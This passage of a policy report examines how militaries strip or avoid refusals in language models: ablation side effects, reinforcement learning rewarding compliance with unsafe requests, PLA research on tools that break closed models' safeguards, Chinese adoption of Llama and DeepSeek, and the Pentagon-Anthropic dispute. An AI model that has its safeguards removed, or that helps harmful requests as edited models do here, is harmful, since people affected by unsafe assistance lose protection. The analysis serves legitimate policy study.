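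The edit may even have improved some summaries. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the edited version kept, although the AI judges' ratings of such omissions differed too often to measure them well. A court official who tried the edited model found it wordier than the original.

The side effects outside the court's work were larger. The share of genuinely harmful requests that the model helped with rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. For a court this is purely a risk, whereas a military may want some of that help. The model also lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. EdgeRunner 20B lost 13.0% of its score on the same test at the setting where it answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, and the edited Gemma 3 12B lost 17.1%. TruthfulQA scores fell in all three models, even where most other scores barely changed.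 This matters for intelligence work because an analyst needs a model that will contradict a plausible falsehood.

### Different judgements where nothing was refused

Ablation can also change decisions unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with share prices, using a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model, and a stripped version of each from the same online publisher. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' reports and an expert debate, and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the coming weeks. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five repetitions of each decision, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models.

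None of the models refused, even before the edit, but the stripped models predicted a rise more often than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had predicted this effect in a registration made in advance. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, because the original and stripped models read identical material. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

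The stripped Gemma model's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the stripped Qwen model's rose by 0.109. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both stripped models used fewer words of doubt, and Qwen's use fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. These counts are weaker evidence, because Fafuła chose the list of words only after running the test.

The stripped models were no better than the originals at predicting prices. General damage doesn't seem to explain the shift either, because the Qwen models followed the instructions equally well before and after the edit on every measure Fafuła used. The stripped Gemma model became a little vaguer. In 85% of cases, down from 95%, it named a specific price or level that would change its conclusion.

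The study covers one task in one language, Polish, and stripped models from one publisher, whose method is not fully public. The results could be due to something particular to that method. Still, if a government used a stripped model to estimate, for example, how likely an attack is to succeed, the estimates could become more optimistic or more confident without any change in the evidence. The confidence results suggest that a government couldn't predict the direction of the change from tests on a different model, and would have to compare the original and edited versions on its own past cases.

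Fafuła also found a fault unrelated to the weights. The stripped Gemma model came with an outdated template, a file that arranges instructions into the format the model was trained on, and the outdated version garbled the instructions. He discarded the affected results and reran that part of the test with the correct template. A ministry that downloads a ready-made stripped model would have to check these accompanying files as well.

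### Training a model without refusal data

FitzGerald and colleagues regard ablation as a stopgap. They argue that a developer can eliminate refusals and keep full accuracy only by doing all of post-training without any examples of refusing on safety grounds. Post-training follows the main training run and teaches a model skills such as following instructions and reasoning through problems. They add that the developer may also need mid-training, an intermediate stage that can add specialised knowledge.

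Other abilities may depend on the part of the model's activations that ablation removes. A model that never learned to refuse would not need ablation. Military training alone isn't enough to remove refusals, since those in EdgeRunner's gpt-oss-20b survived it almost unchanged.

A developer would first need a model without refusal training. The released gpt-oss models don't qualify, because OpenAI already gave them extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and taught them to refuse. The developer would then have to do the rest of post-training itself, which takes many good examples and a lot of computing power. If it used existing models to write those examples, it would have to screen out their refusals. It would also need people with military experience to write and check the tests. EdgeRunner's most trusted test sets are those that experts wrote from scratch.

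Someone would also have to decide which safety behaviours to keep. FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, and keep many others, such as protections against harassment or revealing personal information. They also want strong security around the finished weights, even if the training used only public material.

The study did not build such a model, so its claim that nothing less would be enough is untested. The claim also conflicts with earlier OpenAI work on the same family of models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The researchers gave it an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with only light adjustment of the training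 settings, the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA.

That approach keeps the original post-training and changes only part of its effect, so it is much easier for a government than starting again. It still takes considerable skill. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training system, and they modelled an adversary with expert staff, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. That budget also covered further training in biology and hacking, so removing refusals alone should cost less. The researchers assumed that even this adversary could not train a model of the same quality from scratch.

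The OpenAI team did not test the result on military tasks, where EdgeRunner saw its largest losses. But a defence ministry with a capable team would have good reason to try this kind of extra training before paying for a full post-training run. A ministry without such a team could start with a permissive model or a light edit, and accept that the model will still refuse some requests.

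## Chinese military use, from Llama to DeepSeek

Researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had fine-tuned Meta's Llama for intelligence work by mid-2024, although Meta's terms forbade military use. PLA units have since asked suppliers for systems that run DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese open-weight models. The public record consists mostly of research papers, patents and purchasing notices, so it more often shows what people tried to do or wanted to buy than what they used. The journalists and analysts who have studied this record do not report that anyone removed a model's refusals.

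### ChatBIT

Six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, in a June 2024 paper. Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Others came from two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Cheung (2024) analysed it for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

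The researchers probably started from the original Llama 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, though accounts differ. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B, but they date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama. Llama 2 came out that July. Another version of the Reuters story has "Llama 13B", and so does *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future. Cheung also links the model to Llama 2, but the Meta paper he cites and the training text of one trillion tokens belong to the original.

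The version matters because Meta released the original Llama only as a base model, without refusal training. If the researchers used it, they had no trained refusals to remove. Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat model trained to refuse, so even if the researchers used Llama 2, they may not have had trained refusals to remove.

According to Pomfret and Pang, the Chinese researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records to train ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what it could achieve. But she was comparing it with the data used to train a model from scratch, and the researchers were fine-tuning a finished one. In the 2023 experiments on Llama 2, ten examples were enough to weaken refusals, so 100,000 dialogues should be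 ample to teach a model the vocabulary and format of military questions, though they would not turn a small model into a strong one.

The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang note that the researchers did not elaborate on how they defined performance. According to Cheung, the rival was Vicuna-13B, another small chatbot based on Llama, and the measures were BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. Training on military dialogues could raise these scores simply by teaching the model to phrase its answers like the references. The 90% figure was also a claim about Vicuna's general ability, so beating Vicuna on military questions does not show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4.

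Cheung also describes two of the test questions. One was about the US Army Research Laboratory, and ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The other was about how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness. Refusal training isn't meant to stop either request, and an ordinary chatbot would try to answer both.

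It is not known whether ChatBIT ever entered service. The researchers hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, and Cheung writes that they considered it ready for some military tasks. But Recorded Future found that they warned in the same paper that current language models make up too much to be used directly for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material).

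Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models "is unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it could not take the weights back from people who already had them. The ChatBIT case shows that military researchers fine-tuned a model against its developer's terms, but it is weak evidence that this gave the PLA a useful capability.

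### Other work with American models

Chinese defence companies experimented with Llama too. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of aircraft jamming enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises.

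Police researchers had similar interests. One paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for "intelligence policing", and Cheung mentions studies of such methods in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang Province. The tasks included summarising incidents, classifying events and extracting information from reports. A model that can do these tasks for an insurance company can also do them for a police force, and refusal training does little to block one use while allowing the other.

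PLA-linked researchers have also used models that cannot be downloaded. Recorded Future judges it "very likely" that the PLA and the defence industry have built intelligence tools on OpenAI's models as well as on open ones. In one case, members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force trained smaller models to summarise computer code using the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a technique called distillation. Cheung (2026) found this case in a review of dozens of Chinese papers, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, and notes that Chinese military and academic journals often publish work one or two years after it was done. The papers are therefore weak evidence of which models the PLA's researchers use now.

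### The turn to Chinese models

The PLA was already looking at Chinese models when the ChatBIT story broke in November 2024, so Meta's objection can't have caused the search. In a notice from October 2024, a military buyer asked for GLM models from Zhipu, the company known abroad as Z.ai, to run on an office network where staff could adapt them for local use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes this notice and several later ones, all from an investigation by two US House committees.

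The PLA then came to favour DeepSeek. A Reuters investigation published in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek models and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the same month, counts dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. The two counts probably overlap, since Jamestown shared its findings with Reuters before publication. Both are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts every day.

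Some buyers wanted help with routine office work and others with attacks. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes from several requests that McFaul and Bresnick found in their research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack".

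In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computer systems. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees found the same two phrases in a July 2026 notice for a cyber range. The second notice could describe a new project, repeat the first or use borrowed text, so counting notices is not a reliable way to count projects.

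The switch from Llama to Chinese models was probably incomplete. McFaul and Bresnick mention a PLA laboratory that planned in May 2025 to use "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. If so, the laboratory would still have been using Meta's work.

By 2026, PLA buyers were naming models from more developers. In January they sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May they asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and models from the Chinese company MiniMax. All four had to work on an internal military network with no internet connection.

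### How strong the evidence is

A tender shows what a military office wanted and was willing to request in public. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and reviewed a large subset by hand. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The collection covers every kind of AI, from facial recognition to virtual reality, but it contains no classified documents and ends before the rush to DeepSeek. Because the notices are sensitive and have disappeared from the web, the researchers do not cite them individually, which makes their quotations hard for outsiders to check.

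Contract awards are better evidence, since a supplier has at least won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, had defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (a few million US dollars or more), all for AI hardware. Hardware contracts show that the military bought computers for AI, but not how it used them.

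Companies and researchers with something to promote make the boldest claims. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle running on DeepSeek that it said could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions, and it is unclear what the language model does in the vehicle.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Forty-eight hours would give a team about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison can't be with careful human planning. The system's speed also doesn't show that its assessments were any good.

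Recorded Future is similarly cautious about contractors' claims, warning that companies selling these tools have an incentive to exaggerate. It still judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence, because one defence contractor claims to have supplied it with a DeepSeek model for open-source intelligence work. The claim is specific and plausible, but this contractor has the same incentive to exaggerate.

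The table grades the main cases by the best evidence for each.

| Case | Model | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama 13B | Research paper | Whether it entered service |
| Radar jamming | Llama 2 | Research paper | Any test outside a simulation |
| Cyber ranges | DeepSeek | Tenders | Whether anyone built them |
| Offline software and agent project | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Request for comments | Whether a purchase followed |
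| Drone swarms at Beihang University | DeepSeek | Patent filing | A working system |
| Battlefield scenarios in Xi'an | DeepSeek | Researchers' own summary | Accuracy of the results |
| P60 vehicle | DeepSeek | Maker's claim | The model's role |
| Open-source intelligence tool | DeepSeek | Contractor's claim | Confirmation from the PLA |
| Fighter aircraft research | DeepSeek | User's own statement | Scale and purpose |

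The last case comes closest to confirmed use. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. The institute belongs to the defence industry rather than the PLA, and design research is very different from combat use.

US officials claim more than the documents show. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) writes that PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. That would be stronger evidence than a tender, because it involves development work with a named military unit, but it does not establish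 that the unit has used the system against anyone.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China make a more direct allegation about Zhipu. According to IANS, they said that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, which is notable because both committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models and so have a reason to present the evidence forcefully. The report has a classified annex, so classified evidence may exist.

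Chinese police forces also use these models. The Jamestown Foundation describes plans to use DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, but most of these applications are still pilots. In daily work, officers mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

### Did the PLA need to remove refusals?

The House committees write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They present this as a general risk and do not allege that the PLA has done it. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that it has not, since a military laboratory could edit a model's weights in an afternoon without buying anything.

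The models may have had few refusals to remove. DeepSeek R1 answered two-thirds of the US veterans' questions with its refusal training intact, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent. Chinese forces would presumably ask their questions in Chinese, and neither test shows how often the models would refuse those. Fine-tuning on military data could also weaken refusals as a side effect, as fine-tuning on harmless data has done in other models.

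In the papers that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed, Chinese military researchers worried about inconsistent response times, tests on small samples, data leaks and hostile manipulation of open-source code, rather than refusals. Experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek V3 sometimes produced high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. An officer with that problem needs a more cautious model, and removing refusals would not provide one.

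Some PLA researchers study how to defeat refusals in closed models. Cheung describes a survey paper from the PLA's Army Engineering University that proposes turning methods for breaking a model's safeguards into small, fast tools. The researchers note that such tools work well against commercial models with strong safety training. The work could help attackers, or defenders who want to know how their own systems might fail. But a military that wants its own assistant can get one more easily by downloading a Chinese model than by attacking someone else's service.

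### Why foreign vendors' policies matter little to Beijing

A state with strong AI developers at home can manage well without a foreign model. Meta's terms forbade what the ChatBIT researchers did, but Meta could not stop them. If it had been able to, the PLA could have used GLM, as one of its offices was already doing. Since then, the best open-weight models have come from China, so a Chinese officer who cannot use Claude can use Chinese models that are months behind the best closed ones.

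Beijing also has political reasons to prefer them. Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over important digital systems. Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Communist Party's ideological leadership. An intelligence service that accepts that argument would avoid American models even if their developers were willing to serve it.

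Chinese developers have less room than American ones to refuse to work with the military. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government directs civilian technology towards military needs. The PLA can use a model with public weights without the developer's cooperation. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the government could still press them to supply the PLA privately, an option that countries relying on foreign open weights lack.

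The PLA depends on these companies for better models. McFaul and Bresnick observe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models. American decisions can therefore still affect the PLA indirectly, through the chips those laboratories train on and their ability to distil American models. A usage policy that forbids military applications has much less effect, because the PLA can use a model without being the vendor's customer.

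Recorded Future warns that Chinese models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective. A model may answer every question an analyst asks about Taiwanese public opinion, but slant its answers towards what the Party prefers to believe. Removing the model's refusals would not necessarily correct this slant.

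## What the United States and other governments have done

The United States, like China, has strong AI developers at home. When Anthropic refused the Department of War's contract terms in February 2026, the department replaced Claude mainly with closed models from other American companies. It later signed agreements with two developers of open-weight models, but no public evidence shows that their models took over any of Claude's work.

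### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn they began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

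On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints", a phrase that appears in a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). He was targeting the vendors' rules rather than their models' refusals.

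Pentagon officials say Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. By February, only two restrictions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended each restriction on different grounds. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be grave.

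Hegseth replied that such decisions belong to the government, noting that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. The comparison is a better argument against the surveillance restriction, because Anthropic wanted to forbid something the law might allow. Its objection to autonomous warfare was more like a manufacturer's warning about what a product can't do.

Officials also worried about depending on a supplier that might want a say in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael also said in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that Anthropic had asked its partner Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.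 He called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon". Anthropic denies that it raised concerns about the raid.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused on the 26th, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

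### Claude's own refusals

Claude's refusals had almost nothing to do with the break. In his four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael attributed the growing risk to Anthropic's contract terms, its supposed wish to approve operations, its statements to the press, and its questions about Claude's use in an operation. He also feared that the company might disable the model or hide a backdoor in it.

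The government's lawyers later cited refusals repeatedly in their briefs, pointing to prompts that commercial Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The District Court noted that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance.

The department wanted the contractual right to use Claude as it chose, so removing the model's refusals would not have ended the dispute. An open-weight model with a permissive licence would have provided that right without any editing, as would a closed model from a vendor that accepted the department's terms.

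Other vendors had also shown they would change their products' behavior for the military. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work. That September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the signed contract does not contain the phrase, although a government lawyer had at first told the reporters that the document was the final version.

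A large customer may be able to negotiate for a more compliant closed model. The vendor then does the technical work, and the customer avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes from editing a finished model.

### The designation in court

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The first, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

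On 27 August 2026 the District Court in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It found that officials had acted to punish the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The judge also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written "I think we are very close here." The court overturned the designation and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with the company.

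The second law, from 2018, covers the security of federal supply chains, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law. The court also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

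On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, though the one under the 2010 law was not.

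Neither ruling obliges the department to buy from Anthropic. The California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI vendor and objected only to the wider penalties. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that those penalties could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its agreement with the department was worth. A government that can threaten such losses may be able to make other vendors accept its terms even if it has no good substitute ready.

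### Replacing one closed model with others

In February 2026 Claude was the only leading model available on the military's classified systems, where Palantir supplied it. A senior official admitted to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. By mid-March Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, was calling the disruption "minimal". In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, he said that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models, that Google's Gemini would come next, and that staff could work with them much as they had with Claude. He conceded that Claude was particularly good at coding. Neither man's assessment was neutral, since the first official was speaking during negotiations and Michael was defending a decision already made.

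Among the new suppliers, xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification. OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and said it had secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans. The Intercept concluded that the wording still allowed anything the government considers legal. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department agreed to add protections against domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but they had not signed the new language as of early March.

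OpenAI's contract also lets the department use its models only through the cloud. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, said this would keep the models from being built directly into weapons, sensors or other operational hardware. If she is right, the department replaced Anthropic's written ban on autonomous warfare with a technical restriction that rules out some of the same uses. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for people or machines elsewhere.

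The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic's models took a little under six months by its own account. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. In August, officials told The New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude Gov had switched to other frontier models. They also said that Maven, which analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes, no longer used any Anthropic tools.

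Those figures come from officials who wanted to show that the ban was working. They measure how many systems changed models, but not whether the new models do the job as well. Still, they suggest that the military could replace Claude within months for most of its work.

In mid-July the Air Force told many contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, 180 days after the department's removal order. Within a month it told them to stand by instead. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the order to purge Anthropic was absolute.

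The department also made an exception for Mythos, the model it found hardest to replace. Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department, kept using versions of it on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official told The New York Times that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

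The January usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA probably did not need Anthropic to drop either of its two restrictions. But the exception shows that substitution has limits. Several models were good enough to replace Claude for office work and intelligence analysis, but the department was unwilling to give up Mythos, even though it had labelled Anthropic a security risk, because the alternatives were weaker at something it badly wanted.

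### NVIDIA, Reflection and government-owned environments

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and limits them only to "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA as suppliers of models, and Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers of computing infrastructure.

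Of these companies, NVIDIA and Reflection matter most for open weights. NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also publishes the Nemotron family of open-weight models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a start-up that makes powerful open-source AI. The agreements add open-model developers to the department's approved suppliers and give it an option that does not depend on a closed vendor's willingness to keep supplying it.

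The department can download Nemotron without NVIDIA's permission. An agreement probably helps in other ways, such as with security approval, technical support and running the models on classified machines. It might also give the department early access to the companies' unpublished models. If so, the department would again depend on a vendor for its next model.

Officials did not say when the models would be deployed, which would run first or what the contracts were worth, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had still told Congress and the public little about its use of these tools. The agreements therefore show that the department wanted NVIDIA and Reflection as suppliers, but not that soldiers or analysts use their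 models.

Later official statements don't settle the question either. In August, officials said that "other frontier models" had replaced Claude. They might have meant only the products of OpenAI, Google and xAI, the three rivals Michael had named in March. But the department's May announcement called all eight of its new partners "frontier" companies, so the phrase could also cover an open-weight model.

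A similar difficulty arises with Stanley's statement in March that the department was pursuing several large language models for "government-owned environments". That phrase describes the computers on which a model runs and doesn't mean that the government owns the model, may change its weights, or can see how they work. Claude Gov ran on national security systems that Anthropic could not reach, but it was still a closed model under Anthropic's contract terms. Stanley's models could equally be open-weight or closed models that vendors install for the government.

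The clearest public evidence of use is for closed models on unclassified networks. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, and more than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified information. The military version of ChatGPT is meant to help with paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as travel forms.

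An official told Vincent that the department wanted a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Buying from several closed vendors achieves much of this, since one company can no longer leave the military without a model by refusing its terms. If all the vendors insisted on the same restriction, buying from several would not help, and an open-weight model would be a more important fallback. In 2026 the department did not have to rely on one for this reason.

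### Companies that adapt open-weight models for US forces

Several American companies fine-tune open-weight models for the military. Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers and government agencies, announced Defense Llama in November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to US defence users. Scale AI had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine and related material, and offered the model only in controlled government environments. The announcement is the supplier's own account, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone used the model.

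EdgeRunner AI has published only test results for its two military models, and these can't show whether troops rely on them. Before ablation, EdgeRunner 20B answered far fewer of the veterans' questions than Claude 4.5 Opus, so a unit that replaced Claude with the unedited model could get more refusals.

Most of these companies advertise portability and privacy rather than freedom from refusals. A smaller model can run on a laptop or a vehicle's computer, and the military can train it on material that it would not send to an outside company. The large commercial models usually need a connection to a data centre, and an enemy can jam the connection or destroy the data centre. Defense One mentions Iran's attack on an Amazon facility in Bahrain as an example.

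Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in such start-ups, argued that a model with 85% of the ability that works on a poor battlefield network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach". He conceded that no start-up will beat the big developers on tests of reasoning. He said start-ups should instead make open-source models usable in classified settings by fine-tuning them securely and building specialised versions for intelligence, surveillance and command. Jason Rathje of the company webAI said that defence organisations want to control the model, the machines that run it and the data.

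Williams reported strong interest from military customers, especially US Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command. His statement is weaker evidence than a contract would be, because he profits if such companies succeed, described interest rather than purchases, and did not identify a base model or a fielded system.

Some companies doubt that adapting a general model is enough. Smack Technologies, which raised $32 million soon after the break with Anthropic, trains its AI on data relevant to combat. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, said that commercial language models can't work out which munitions and sensors must be where, and when. An operation may require aircraft arriving from different parts of the world to act in order, a set number of seconds apart. If he is right, neither a new contract nor removing its refusals would make an ordinary language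 model suitable for planning a large strike.

The table compares the replacements with the open-weight alternatives. For the closed products, "changes" means a version that the vendor prepared for government.

| Model or supplier | Weights | Known changes for government | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Closed | Government version | On GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Closed | Military version | On GenAI.mil since August 2026 |
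| xAI's Grok | Closed | Approved version, details not public | On GenAI.mil since August 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Publishes open-weight models | Not public | Agreement for classified networks |
| Reflection | Develops open models | Not public | Agreement for classified networks |
| Models Stanley mentioned | Not public | Not public | Plans in March 2026 |
| Defense Llama | Open-weight base, Llama 3 | Fine-tuned | Supplier's announcement |
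| EdgeRunner 20B | Open-weight base, gpt-oss-20b | Fine-tuned, with refusals removed in tests | Company's tests |

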